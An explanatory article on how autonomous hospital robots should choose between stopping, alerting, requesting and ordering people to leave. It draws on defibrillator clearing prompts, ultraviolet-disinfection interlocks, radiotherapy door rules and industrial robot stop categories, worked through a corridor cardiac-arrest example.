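# When an autonomous medical robot should stop, raise an alert or order people to leave

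## Medical robots and orders to leave

A medical robot is a machine that does physical work in health care, such as carrying supplies, disinfecting rooms, holding surgical instruments or moving patients, with some independence from the people in charge of it. Most of the time it shares a building with patients, staff and visitors, and nobody has to make way for it. In an emergency, it may need room to work, it may be in the way of a stretcher, or it may be about to do something that could injure a bystander. Its designers could have it give an order to leave, which is an instruction that a person must move out of a stated area. An order is stronger than a warning, which leaves people to judge what to do, or a request, which they may refuse.

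An order to leave can be right for one person and wrong for another. A non-essential person is someone whose presence serves neither the patient's care or support nor the person's own safety when the order is given. A wrongful order is one that reaches someone who should have stayed.

### What the robots do near patients today

Delivery robots work mainly in corridors. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, carries supplies, laboratory samples, medicines and protective equipment, which its maker, Diligent Robotics, calls "non-patient-facing tasks". In October 2025 the company reported that Moxi robots were in more than 25 US hospitals and had made over 1.25 million deliveries. Their successor, Moxi 2.0, began to reach hospitals in August 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). The company's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz,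 said at the time that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" among fast-moving people, doors and carts, and that the new one can move with more confidence. This is the maker's own account, and it concerns moving through a crowd, which is a different skill from telling people to leave.

Most disinfection robots emit ultraviolet light strong enough to damage skin and eyes, so people cannot safely be in the room while they are running. Cleaning staff wheel some models into place, while others, such as the UVD Robot from the Danish company Blue Ocean Robotics, drive themselves from room to room.

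Surgical robots touch the patient, but a surgeon usually moves them. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023 and sorted them by autonomy. Their scale runs from Level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, to Level 5, where no human takes part. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% of FDA-cleared surgical robots are at Level 1 and 6% are at Level 3, where the robot carries out a task while a surgeon supervises. *Surgery 4.0* describes established exceptions, such as lasers that reshape the eye and machines that mill bone for an implant, which carry out a surgeon-approved plan under supervision. Cataract surgery may follow. In ten robotic operations in October 2025, the surgeon fully controlled five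 and combined control with supervision in the other five, according to *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons.

Patient transport is at an earlier stage. The start-up Rovex has built a robot that grips the wheels of an ordinary stretcher, bed or wheelchair and tows it. *Rovex and Sphaira pioneer autonomous patient transport* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Florida hospital was testing the robot's navigation but not yet using it to move patients. Mitchell invests in robotics companies and mostly relays what founders told him. Rovex's founder, the emergency doctor David Crabb, told him that the first things the company installs are an emergency stop button and a release that lets people grab the robot and move it out of their way.

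Triage robots, which would assess casualties and sort them by urgency, remain largely a research aim. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs a competition in triage technology and was still looking for designs in May 2026. *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (Peck, 2026) describes a call for small robots that could assess wounds, link up to drag a soldier ten metres onto a stretcher, and clamp around a limb as a tourniquet. Proposals had to meet only two of the call's four requirements.

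*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The robots had five roles: open-ended conversation, structured coaching or therapy, cognitive assessment, passing information between patients and clinicians, and physical help such as feeding or guided exercise. Most projects put a language model into an existing humanoid or tabletop robot and left the movement controls largely unchanged. These robots can hold a flexible conversation but have little ability to perceive the room or act in it.

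Qiu and colleagues judged the safety mechanisms in this research "relatively modest". Developers wrote prompts that forbid medical advice, restricted answers to approved hospital sources, routed unclear inputs to a safe stock reply, or had the robot summarise symptoms for a clinician instead of advising the patient. These mechanisms limit what a robot may tell a patient, but not where it stands or whom it displaces. Few studies reported how their systems failed, how often they came close to failing, how often they passed a problem to a human, or when a caregiver or clinician should step in. The review is a Perspective article and not a systematic count, so "few" is Qiu and colleagues' judgement. Browne and colleagues, who did publish a figure, found that 47% of logged inputs ended in a fallback reply because the system could not interpret them confidently. A chat can continue after a fallback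 reply, but the failure is much more serious when a robot has just told a woman to leave and cannot interpret "I'm her daughter". Qiu and colleagues also cite a dementia-care comparison in which people found a physical robot harder to use than a speaker or a tablet because they had to remember its name to address it. A stranger who objects to a robot's order in a corridor would not know its name.

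The published descriptions of these robots contain no mention of a general authority to order people out. The robots they cover work around people, wait until staff have emptied a room, or stop when someone appears. A hospital could still have given a robot wider powers that these descriptions don't cover.

### Stopping, alerting, requesting and ordering

A single event, such as a visitor stepping too close, could lead a robot to respond in any of four ways, which differ in who has to act next.

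| Act | Who has to act | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping: the machine halts a movement or an emission | The machine | A needless stop delays care; a missed stop injures someone |
| Alerting: the machine signals a danger or an event | Anyone who judges that the signal concerns them | A false alert wastes attention; a missed one leaves people unaware |
| Requesting: the machine asks for help or for room | The person it asks, who may refuse | The request pulls someone away from more important work |
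| Ordering: the machine instructs a person to leave an area | The person it addresses, who has no choice offered | A wrongful order removes someone the patient needs; a missing order leaves someone in danger |

Stopping is the only one of the four that works without anybody's cooperation, so it is the natural first resort when the robot itself is the hazard. But a robot that halts across a corridor blocks it, and a robot attached to a patient may do harm by going still. Engineers also distinguish a stop that a person triggers from one that the robot's own sensors trigger.

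A hospital can underestimate how much staff time a robot's requests take. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, point out that every delivery by robot is also a request to staff, because someone has to load the robot, receive the item and sometimes clean the machine. They simulated two delivery robots on 33,079 recorded transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Under a dispatch rule that forecast the staff time each robot trip would take and chose the option with the least lateness, 46% of robot trips began when every transporter was busy, compared with 18% when the simulation assigned the same number of trips at random. A rule that sent a robot only if idle workers could serve it halved the requests to staff and also reduced lateness, mostly by sending robots less often. These percentages apply to one modelled hospital, because the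 simulation assumed the mix of tasks and the time each step takes. The same problem should still arise in emergencies, because a robot programmed only to finish its own task quickly will tend to request help when staff are busiest, and during a resuscitation nearly everyone who could help is busy.

The same words, such as "Please step back", can be a request or an order, depending on whether the person may decline. People who mistake a request for an order may abandon a post they had good reason to keep, while those who make the opposite mistake may stay in the path of a real hazard. People learn from an alert that something is wrong but not what to do, so some will leave, some will stay, and some will come closer to look.

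### Three reasons to clear a space

**The machine endangers people.** Ultraviolet disinfection is the best-documented case. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for LightStrike+* describes a robot that may run only in an unoccupied room. A cleaner chooses the room on a screen, presses a physical button and walks out, and the cycle starts only after the robot's sensors detect that the cleaner has left. A motion detector inside the room faces the door and ends the cycle if anyone comes in. Outside, a cone has a countdown display and a stop control, and a placard on the door reads "DO NOT ENTER". A trained cleaner empties the room, and the robot never tells anyone to leave.

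Self-driving models follow the same pattern. The International Federation of Robotics' *Cleaning robots reduce infections in hospitals and public spaces* (2021) notes that the room must be empty and that the UVD Robot stops emitting UV light at any unexpected movement. Its maker, Blue Ocean Robotics, promises that the robot will stop immediately if its sensors detect a person. In the US, an FDA order that took effect on 10 September 2026 requires the whole class of device to have protections against operating in an occupied room, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Classifies Whole-Room Microbial-Reduction Devices as Class II for Enhanced Regulation*.

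Designers can sometimes remove the danger so that people don't have to leave the room. *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology* compares five ultraviolet robots, four of which could not run with cleaning staff present. The fifth, a smaller machine called Violet, has a lamp too weak to harm skin or eyes in a short exposure, but it still met the study's target of cutting most germs more than tenfold at one to two metres.

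**People obstruct care.** A person may block access to the patient or distract those giving treatment. The robot may be harmless in such cases, and stopping it would not solve the problem. In *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025) studied simulated resuscitations in which professional actors played the patient's relatives. The actors cried, shouted at the team and interrupted with questions about the patient's condition. Supporting the family was one goal of the training exercise, so this behaviour was not treated as a reason to remove them. Some participants were child life specialists, who help children and families through treatment, and they dealt with the actors directly. Deciding whether a relative is obstructing care takes clinical and human judgement, and cannot be done just by counting the people near the bed.

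**The patient needs privacy.** Someone receiving emergency treatment may be half undressed, unconscious and unable to object to onlookers. This can be a reason to send people away even when nobody is in danger or in the way. Often they don't have to leave, since a screen, a turned back or a lowered phone may be enough. The robot's camera can also intrude on the patient's privacy. The robotic supply cart in *RFM-HRI* (2026), a collection of recordings of people's reactions when a medical robot fails, carried a camera that filmed the interaction from the robot's position. If a robot sends away a bystander for filming but records the same scene itself, it protects the patient's privacy only in part.

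The reason for ordering people to leave determines where the order applies and when it ends. If the machine is a hazard, the order covers everyone within its reach, however useful they are, until it stops. If people are obstructing the machine, the order covers only those in the way and ends when they step aside. If the reason is privacy, the order depends on who can see or record the patient, so a person ten metres away with a phone may matter more than a porter standing close with his back turned.

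### A collapse in a corridor

The running example is a patient who collapses in a hospital corridor in cardiac arrest. A robot arrives with a defibrillator, a device that delivers an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm. Ten other people are nearby.

The patient, who is in cardiac arrest, needs three of the people present. A nurse is giving chest compressions, and if she leaves and nobody replaces her, the compressions stop. The time without compressions is called hands-off time. A doctor is directing treatment. The patient's daughter is interpreting because the patient and the staff share no language. She can answer questions about the patient's illnesses and medicines now, and explain what is happening if the patient wakes.

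The other seven are non-essential: two porters, three visitors, a person filming on a phone, and a wheelchair user who cannot move away quickly.

Ordering everybody to leave would be correct for seven of the ten people, but it could kill the patient if the nurse obeyed. Simple sorting rules do little better. A rule that lets staff stay and sends the public away would keep two porters nobody needs and wrongly remove the daughter, who looks like a fourth visitor. A rule that lets whoever is closest to the patient stay would allow the person filming to remain by pushing forward. The wheelchair user cannot leave at once, and a hurried attempt to turn in a crowded corridor may block the doctor's way. They may need time, or help from one of the porters, who would then have a reason to be there.

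The reasons for clearing the space also change from minute to minute. While the robot drives up, the concern is people in its path, unless it can go round them. During the shock, everyone, including the nurse, must let go of the patient for a few seconds. Defibrillators already prompt people to do this, and nobody has to leave the corridor for it. The person filming is a privacy problem throughout.

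There is very little direct evidence on how a robot should handle this scene. The most similar machine in the field is a drone that carries a defibrillator. In a study in Clemmons, North Carolina, which Duke Health describes, the drone takes off when someone reports a cardiac arrest to the emergency number. It is meant to save time, because survival can reach 70% if someone uses a defibrillator within two to three minutes, and ambulance crews often need eight to ten. The drone flies itself to the address, descends to 100 feet and lowers the device on a winch without entering the crowd. A human dispatcher gives the bystander all the instructions.

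The closest indoor experiment used actors. Tanjim and colleagues recruited 115 health workers for twelve sessions in which teams tried to save a simulated 12-month-old boy. Some teams had an ordinary crash cart, which holds emergency drugs and equipment. Others had a robotic cart that indicated which drawer held an item, either by speech or by blinking lights. A hidden operator controlled it. Participants who heard speech reported the least effort, and the difference in effort between the groups was statistically significant (p = .006). But only 45 workload questionnaires came back, and the combined test across all the workload measures was not significant (p = .086). At most, the study suggests that a cart can speak during a resuscitation without adding to the team's load. *RFM-HRI* adds recordings from a hospital and a laboratory of what people do when a similar cart fails to help them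 find an item. Both projects studied carts that help people find items, and neither tested whether staff or relatives would obey a cart that told them to leave.

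## Machines that already clear people from around a patient

Defibrillators, ultraviolet robots and radiotherapy units can all injure bystanders, so people have to move away before the shock or radiation starts. With a defibrillator, everyone has to let go of the patient for a few seconds. An ultraviolet robot can run only in an empty room, and a radiotherapy unit only when everyone except the patient is outside a closed door. The designers of these machines have already had to work out how to tell whether people are clear and what to do if they aren't. Designers of a robot that orders people to leave would have to solve the same problems.

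### The defibrillator, from pads to shock

Public defibrillators are built for people with no training. Physio-Control's *LIFEPAK CR2 Defibrillator Operating Instructions* (2016) cover a typical one. Opening the lid switches the device on, and a recorded voice then leads the user through the steps:

1. The user bares the patient's chest, pulls a red handle to reveal two adhesive pads, and sticks them where the pictures show.
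2. The voice prompts "Do not touch patient" and "Analyzing heart rhythm" play while software checks whether a shock could help. If the patient moves, the prompt is "Motion detected; stop motion".
3. If the software advises a shock, the device charges and the prompt "Everyone clear" follows.
4. On a semi-automatic model, the next prompt is "Press flashing button", and the user gives the shock by pressing it. On a fully automatic model, the prompts are "Do not touch patient" and "Delivering shock", and the shock follows without anyone pressing anything.
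5. The voice tells the user to start chest compressions, and a ticking sound sets the pace.

The Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) tell rescuers to make sure that nobody touches the patient while the defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm or delivers a shock, so people have to let go twice for each shock. "Everyone clear" is an order, since nobody is offered the chance to decline, but it covers only the patient's body and whatever is touching it, so a person can obey by lifting their hands.

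The semi-automatic model cancels the shock if nobody presses the button within 15 seconds, but the fully automatic one cannot cancel a shock once the software has advised it, and its power button does not work while the pads are on a patient. The motion alert applies to the rhythm analysis, and the manual describes no sensor that checks for a bystander's hand on the patient when the shock is delivered. The user is responsible for making sure that nobody is touching the patient.

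### Semi-automatic against fully automatic

Experiments with untrained people have not shown the semi-automatic device to be safer, even though a person can look around before pressing the button.

Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students in their first weeks at university, before any medical courses. Half used a semi-automatic training defibrillator on a manikin and half used a fully automatic one. Without any instruction, 226 of the 236 delivered a shock. The researchers counted students as safe if they were clear of the manikin when the shock came. By that measure, 92.4% of the semi-automatic group and 95.8% of the automatic group were safe, a difference of four students between groups of 118. After a 15-minute lecture, the figures rose to 95.8% and 97.5%.

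The automatic device also had drawbacks. Its users took longer to deliver the first shock, averaging 85 seconds against 78. In the second round, the voice prompts confused three of them, who looked for a shock button and switched the device off. Disabling the power button while the pads are attached, as the CR2 does, should prevent that mistake, but it also removes one way of stopping the machine.

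Each student in this experiment worked alone, so only the person following the prompts could be in danger. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers* (2008) describes a harder test, in which a bystander was touching the victim's upper arm. The researchers analysed 150 untrained users. Both the rescuer and the bystander were clear at the moment of the shock in 34% of cases with the fully automatic device and 18% with the semi-automatic one (p = .03), so somebody was touching the victim in most cases with either device. The researchers had to exclude 26 of the 176 people they recruited, which left uneven groups of 68 and 82. This makes the exact gap between the devices uncertain, but the high failure rate in both groups is harder to attribute to the exclusions.

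The researchers suggest that the gap arose because the automatic device gives additional instructions and because people using the semi-automatic one interacted less with the bystander. If the second reason is right, the button drew the user's attention to the machine when they should have been looking at the people around it.

Training does not reliably fix this. *Assessing student paramedic visual and verbal checks for defibrillation safety* (Boyle, Williams and Ross, 2015) reports on 24 student paramedics, all trained in defibrillation, who each handled two simulated cardiac arrests. In one of them, a bystander kept trying to touch the patient. The students looked around the scene before a shock less than half the time, and their own accounts of what they had checked often disagreed with the assessor's. Nobody received an accidental shock in either simulation, so failing to look does not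 always mean that someone is touching the patient. The study was small, and the students had volunteered.

Requiring someone to press a button also adds a step that they can fail to carry out. Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support*, list not delivering a shock when instructed among the common errors in using defibrillators, along with continuing compressions during the analysis and removing the device too early. They conclude from simulation studies that fully automatic devices increase safety, reduce error and shorten the time to a shock. The results from Beckers and colleagues weakly support the conclusion about safety and contradict the one about time. Smyth and colleagues base their conclusion about time on other simulations, and the time to a shock probably depends on how each model's prompts and delays are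 programmed.

Defibrillators can tolerate so much imperfect clearing because an accidental shock rarely does serious harm. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009) reviewed the medical literature and found 29 reported adverse events involving people other than the patient, 15 of them during ordinary resuscitation. Tingling and minor burns were frequent, but no report described immediately life-threatening injury or lasting disability from a shock given to a patient. People probably don't report every tingle, so these reports are a poor guide to how often bystanders are shocked. They are better evidence of how severe the injuries are, since a death would be more likely to reach a journal. By contrast, each minute of delay to a shock lowers the probability of surviving to leave hospital by 3–6% in patients whose heart rhythm a shock can correct, according to Smyth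 and colleagues.

### What the prompts cost in hands-off time

Every prompt that makes a rescuer let go adds to the time without chest compressions. Doctors pay particular attention to the pause around the shock, from the last compression before it to the first one after it. European guidelines recommend keeping this pause under 10 seconds.

Schäfer, Witwer and colleagues (2022) tested four common defibrillators in *Einfluss verschiedener automatisierter externer Defibrillatoren auf die Hands-off-Intervalle von Ersthelfern*, a German-language study of how the devices affect first aiders' pauses. First-year medical students used them alone on manikins, and the researchers analysed 70 attempts. None of the devices met the 10-second limit on pauses, and each had at least one voice passage longer than 10 seconds. The longest was a 28-second passage on a Schiller device, which told the user that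 no shock was needed and how to continue compressions and breaths. When no shock was needed, compressions began on average nearly two minutes after the start.

A shorter shock instruction did not always mean a shorter pause. The Lifepak 1000 had the shortest instruction, at 4.4 seconds, while the one on the Philips FR3 lasted 21 seconds. The time from the start of the first analysis to the shock averaged 28 seconds on the Lifepak and 16 on the Philips. The Lifepak's analysis took longer, and Philips users pressed the button about five seconds after the instruction began, without waiting for the rest of it.

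*Quality of basic life support* (Müller, Poenicke and colleagues, 2015) shows how much people gain by acting early. A resuscitation instructor used eight devices on a simulator, first waiting for each prompt to finish and then acting as soon as they knew the right action.

| Measure, with a heart rhythm that needs a shock | Waiting for each prompt to end | Acting early | No defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
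| Pause around the shock | 12–46 seconds | 1–19 seconds | – |
| Time to first compression | 50–148 seconds | 16–41 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Share of the five minutes without blood flow | 37–72% | 32–37% | 26% |

The ranges run from the best device to the worst. One skilled person produced all these figures, which separates the device's contribution from the user's, but real beginners would be less consistent. A user who waits for the voice prompts to finish can leave the patient without blood flow for most of the first five minutes. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which every extra five seconds of pause around the shock was associated with a 14% fall in survival to hospital discharge. This association may partly reflect how difficult the patients were to treat.

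These differences between devices may matter less with trained users. *Differences in Automated External Defibrillator Types in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers real cardiac arrests treated by police first responders in Vienna. Devices from two makers were each faster on some steps, but overall measures, such as the time from the emergency call to the first shock, did not differ significantly.

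One way to shorten the pause in compressions without rushing anybody is to analyse the heart rhythm while compressions continue. Physio-Control says its CR2 can do this, so rescuers have to stop only to stand clear and deliver the shock, and need not stop at all if no shock is advised. The other way is to have a machine do the compressions. *Efficacy of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Using Automatic Compression—Defibrillation Apparatus* reports on a device that both compresses the chest and gives the shock. In animals, it cut hands-off time from 22.5 seconds to 11. The interval between charging and shock fell from 8 seconds to 3, plausibly because no rescuer had to let go and step back first. In a simulation with 20 emergency staff, hands-off time fell from 94 seconds to 75. A robot that took over compressions would no longer need to clear the nurse's hands from the chest, but it would still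 need to keep other people's hands off the patient.

### The ultraviolet robot's start sequence

A disinfection robot's ultraviolet light is more dangerous, but the robot has far more time to clear people away. The start sequence in UVD Robots' *User Manual UVD Robot Model B* (2019) makes it hard for the operator to be in the room when the lamps come on.

A cleaner picks a room on a tablet, and the robot drives to it. The cleaner takes the tablet out of the robot, opens the door and lets the robot drive in. The cleaner then works through a safety checklist on the tablet and presses a flashing button on the robot. After leaving and shutting the door, the cleaner hangs the tablet on the outside and presses "Start disinfection" on it. If the cleaner misses a step or changes the order, the robot's disinfection lamps stay off.

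A separate hardware system requires a live link to the tablet, a start signal from the tablet, a press of the physical button, a sufficiently charged battery and a minimum delay for people to leave (8 seconds by default) before the lamps can turn on. It turns the lamps off after a maximum running time, 30 minutes by default. These defaults come from one version of the manual for one model, and other versions may differ.

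The eight-second delay is a minimum. The lamps stay off after it ends until someone presses the tablet outside, so a cleaner who needs a minute to get out can take it. A robot that started automatically after eight seconds would be much riskier for a wheelchair user or anyone else who moves slowly.

Once the lamps are on, the tablet acts as a door sensor. If the door moves, the tablet moves with it and the disinfection stops. The robot and the tablet also exchange a "deadman signal" every few milliseconds, and the lamps can run only while that signal continues. If the tablet fails or the connection drops, the lamps go off. After an interruption, someone has to press "retry" and complete the checklist again before the robot carries on from where it stopped.

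This is an interlock, a condition that must hold before a hazardous function can start or continue. It works well when someone opens the door, but it doesn't protect a person who never left, such as a patient asleep behind a curtain. The manual's description of the safety system includes no sensor for people inside the room, so their safety depends on the cleaner having checked the room. Other versions may detect them with sensors that Blue Ocean Robotics promises.

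Staff can also weaken the door sensor. If disinfection keeps stopping, the manual suggests changing the frequency of the deadman signal, and users can adjust how much movement the tablet tolerates. A hospital with a draughty corridor has a reason to allow more movement, because staff must return to the room and complete another checklist after each false stop.

This arrangement depends on having a door. For open spaces, Singapore's National Environment Agency (NEA), in *Safety Guidelines for Use of UVC Devices in Commercial/Industrial Settings*, tells operators to restrict access and keep the robot a safe distance from people. Someone has to watch the boundary because there are no walls to keep people out.

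### The radiotherapy room

Radiotherapy is the only one of the three that deliberately exposes the patient to the hazard while everyone else leaves. The clearest published requirements concern units that contain a radioactive source, such as the remote afterloader, which sends the source down a tube into or beside the tumour. Linear accelerators, which generate their beam electrically, come under other rules.

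The Illinois Emergency Management Agency's *Safety Precautions for Remote Afterloader Units* requires an electrical interlock on every door to the treatment room. The interlock must prevent treatment from starting until every door is closed, and must return the source to its shielding if a door opens. After an interruption, the source must stay shielded until all the doors are closed and an operator resets the control at the console. This deliberate reset resembles that of an emergency stop.

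For most units, the room must also have a viewing system and an intercom. Their stated purpose is to let staff at the console observe the patient continuously, but staff could also spot a colleague on the screen who had stayed behind.

Like the ultraviolet robot's tablet, a door interlock cannot detect someone who is already inside, so some treatment rooms also have a last-person-out button. A staff member checks the room, presses the button inside it, and then has a short time to leave and close the door. The treatment cannot start unless someone presses the button. This works because the person has to walk into the room to press it, and is then in a good position to see who is there. The Illinois rule does not require this button.

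The regulations also include safeguards in case the interlock fails. A source can jam outside its shielding, so anyone entering must use a radiation monitor to confirm that levels have returned to normal. Emergency equipment has to be nearby. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety procedures and instructions for remote afterloader units* requires written instructions at the console for this kind of failure, and staff must practise them at least once a year. A robot designer could borrow the idea of an independent check, because people need a way to tell that a hazardous robot is safe to approach after it stops, other than the robot's own announcement.

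The federal rule also lets the authorised physician, the radiation safety officer or the authorised medical physicist approve people to be in the room during treatment. No one else may be there with the patient, and the machine has no part in the decision.

### Does a spoken instruction need backing?

The three machines compare as follows:

| | Defibrillator | Ultraviolet robot | Radiotherapy unit |
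|---|---|---|---|
| **Who or what decides that people must clear** | Software, after analysing the heart rhythm | The cleaner who starts the cycle | Staff who start the treatment |
| **Check that people are clear** | The user looks; a motion alert works during analysis | The cleaner looks; a door sensor works during the cycle | Staff look, in person or by camera; a door interlock works throughout |
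| **If someone stays** | The shock can go ahead and may pass through them | The lamps can run if the cleaner misses them and no sensor inside detects them | The source can come out if staff miss them |
| **What clearing costs the patient** | Seconds without compressions | Nothing, because the patient is elsewhere | Time alone in the room |

A designer could conclude from this that a machine should never rely on a spoken instruction alone and should always back it with a physical check or a human act. The experiment with the bystander supports the first half of this rule, because people heard the defibrillator's prompts and in most cases somebody was still touching the victim when the shock came.

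Requiring a human act adds safety when the act is difficult to perform without looking at, or leaving, the hazardous area. The semi-automatic device required someone to press a flashing button as well as giving voice prompts, but it did no better than the automatic one. Pressing that button shows only that someone followed the machine's instruction. The ultraviolet robot's final button is more useful because it is on a tablet that is meant to be kept outside the door, so pressing it there shows that at least the cleaner has left. The last-person-out button is more useful still, because a person has to go through the space that needs checking to press it.

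Physical checks have a different weakness because they often measure a stand-in for what matters. A closed door is good evidence that nobody has come in, but someone may already have been inside when it closed. The case for interlocks also rests on engineering logic and regulation. The UVD Robots manual and the radiotherapy rules explain what the interlocks must do but give no failure rates, so the interlocks' reliability can't be compared numerically with the results of the defibrillator experiments.

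How much a machine should check before acting also depends on how much harm a delay could do. An ultraviolet robot should wait ten minutes if it needs that long to confirm that the room is empty, because the delay harms nobody. A defibrillator that withheld its shock until every sensor agreed would protect bystanders from what is usually a tingle or a minor burn, but the patient could die because of the delay.

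In the corridor, the patient's daughter may well be holding her parent's hand, like the bystander with a hand on the victim's arm. The nurse knows to let go at "Everyone clear", but the daughter may not realise that the words include her. There is no door to put a sensor on, and if the doctor is looking at the shock button, nobody is watching the daughter. It would be sensible for one person to watch for hands on the patient while compressions continue, so that the check doesn't lengthen the pause before the shock. The robot's camera could check at the same time and prompt the daughter directly. This is a design suggestion that none of these studies tested.

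None of the three machines has to judge who is essential. A defibrillator gives the nurse and an onlooker the same prompt, which does little harm because the nurse can resume chest compressions within seconds. The ultraviolet robot needs everyone to leave, and in radiotherapy the staff decide any exceptions beforehand. If a robot ordered the same ten people out of the corridor for several minutes, it would have to distinguish the nurse, the doctor and the daughter from the other seven, and none of these machines has a method for that.

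## Stopping or moving the robot first

A robot that stops or moves out of the way does not have to decide who is essential. If it is rolling towards the nurse in the corridor, braking protects her, the daughter and everyone else, and nobody has to leave the patient. If it is blocking a stretcher, it can back away. The robot should therefore first try to remove any hazard or obstruction it is causing, and ask people to move only if that fails or would harm the patient.

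Mistakes also do less harm when the robot moves first. If it backs off unnecessarily, it loses a few seconds and can return, but a mistaken order to the nurse interrupts the compressions.

### Three ways to stop a machine

An international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts the power to its motors at once.
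- **Category 1:** the machine uses its motors to brake under control, and cuts the power when it is standing still.
- **Category 2:** the machine brakes under control and keeps the power on, so the motors can hold its position.

A category 0 stop is the least predictable kind. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, describes it as an uncontrolled stop in which each joint brakes as fast as possible and the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. The company reserves category 0 for faults in the safety controls and movements that exceed a safety limit, when engineers can no longer rely on the controls to stop the arm.

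The categories describe only what happens to the power. Emergency stops and protective stops differ in what triggers them and how they end. Omron's HD-1500, an industrial mobile robot rated for loads of up to 1,500 kg, uses category 1 for both. When its laser scanners detect an object inside the protected zone, the robot makes a protective stop. It waits at least two seconds, checks that the zone is clear, and drives on by itself. When a person presses the red button, the robot makes an emergency stop and stays where it is until somebody releases the button and switches the motors back on.

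Automatic restarting suits a warehouse aisle, where a worker crosses and leaves. In a corridor with ten people around a patient, a visitor might step out of the zone and then back into it just as the robot sets off. A hospital robot should therefore signal that it is about to move, and after a real collision it should not restart by itself. The *AGV and AMR System Design Manual* (2023) of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, requires a delivery vehicle that has stopped because it touched something to stay stopped until staff have found out what happened and corrected any safety problem.

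Makers use the same names for different stops. Omron's protective stop cuts the motor power, while Universal Robots lists its own as category 2, which keeps the power on and holds the robot's position. A nurse cannot tell from a motionless arm which kind of stop it has made, so the robot has to show which. The Veterans Affairs manual requires vehicles to flash all four corner lights together after an intentional stop and in sequence after a fault, with a spoken explanation in both cases.

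Protective stops can also be inactive at low speed. According to Omron's *Mobile Robot LD Safety Guide* (2019), which covers a smaller series of robots, the laser's protective zones are active only above 0.3 metres per second, or 0.225 on some models. Below that speed, the robot still uses the laser data to avoid obstacles, but without the safety-rated stop as a backup. When the robot turns on the spot, an obstacle in its way does not trigger an emergency stop, and Omron tells people to stand back. A robot beside a patient would spend much of its time moving slowly and turning on the spot.

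### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot covers some distance between detecting a person and standing still. If it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a*, the distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Suppose a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, a walking pace, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 0.24 metres before braking and 0.72 metres while braking, a total of 0.96 metres. If a visitor steps out 0.8 metres ahead, the robot will hit them at nearly half its original speed, even though its sensors and brakes worked perfectly.

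Slowing down early helps more than reacting faster. An instant reaction would shorten the stopping distance by only 0.24 metres, but halving the speed cuts it to 0.30 metres, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The Veterans Affairs manual limits vehicles to 60 feet per minute, about 0.3 metres per second, where they pass within half a metre of a fixed object. With the same reaction time and braking, a robot at that speed would stop in about 0.11 metres.

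Harder braking also shortens the distance, but it can throw the load. Omron's *HD-1500 Platform Safety and Unpacking Guide* gives 1.3 metres per second squared as the lowest emergency braking setting owners may use. At that setting and its top speed of 1.8 metres per second, the robot needs about 1.25 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers while reacting. Omron makes the owner responsible for keeping the load stable during such a stop, and warns that liquids on the floor can lengthen the stopping distance. At a resuscitation, the load may be a tall stand of equipment and the floor may be wet. The guide also warns against expecting the brakes to work as specified if a person suddenly steps into the robot's path, as frightened relatives sometimes do.

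### When "power off" is the wrong safe state

A safe state is the condition in which a machine does the least harm after a fault or a stop. For a delivery robot, that usually means standing still with the brakes on, somewhere out of the way. A robot attached to a patient, or holding one up, may need power to stay safe.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a "normal stop", which must bring the robot to rest safely, for example without letting go of its load. The requirement is partly meant to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch. ISO 10218 doesn't cover medical robots, but dropping a load matters far more with these robots because the load may be a person.

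Which state is safe depends on what the machine is doing to the patient. The four cases here are based on how such machines work, not on trials that compared one response with another.

**A chest-compression device that fails should release the chest and alert the team to take over.** These devices push a piston or tighten a band on the chest about 100 times a minute. If the power fails while the piston is down, the chest cannot spring back and the heart cannot refill, so the piston should rise by itself. An alarm should prompt the team to start compressions by hand. Staff need to be able to unfasten the frame within seconds, because it may cover the place where their hands must go. An ordinary protective stop would be a poor fit because a doctor's sleeve could trigger it and interrupt the patient's circulation. The low-battery alarm should sound while the device can still run long enough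 for the team to prepare.

A robot that is supposed to hand over to a person must not send that person away. For example, while the machine is compressing the chest, the nurse may look non-essential because her hands are free, but she is there to take over if it stops.

**A surgical arm inside a patient should hold its position under power while the surgeon decides whether to open the jaws and withdraw the instrument.** A category 0 stop could shift the tip of the instrument as the joints brake. The size of the shift depends on the arm's design, but a few millimetres may be enough to tear tissue. Withdrawing automatically is also dangerous, because the jaws may be gripping a blood vessel and the software may lack information about what is in the instrument's path. If the power has failed completely, brakes have to hold the arm, and the surgeon needs a manual release that works without electricity.

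A robot can safely hold still only for a while. If the patient's heart stops during the operation, the team needs to reach the chest, and an arm holding its position is in the way. Staff should rehearse freeing the instruments and swinging the arms clear, as radiotherapy staff practise for a jammed radioactive source.

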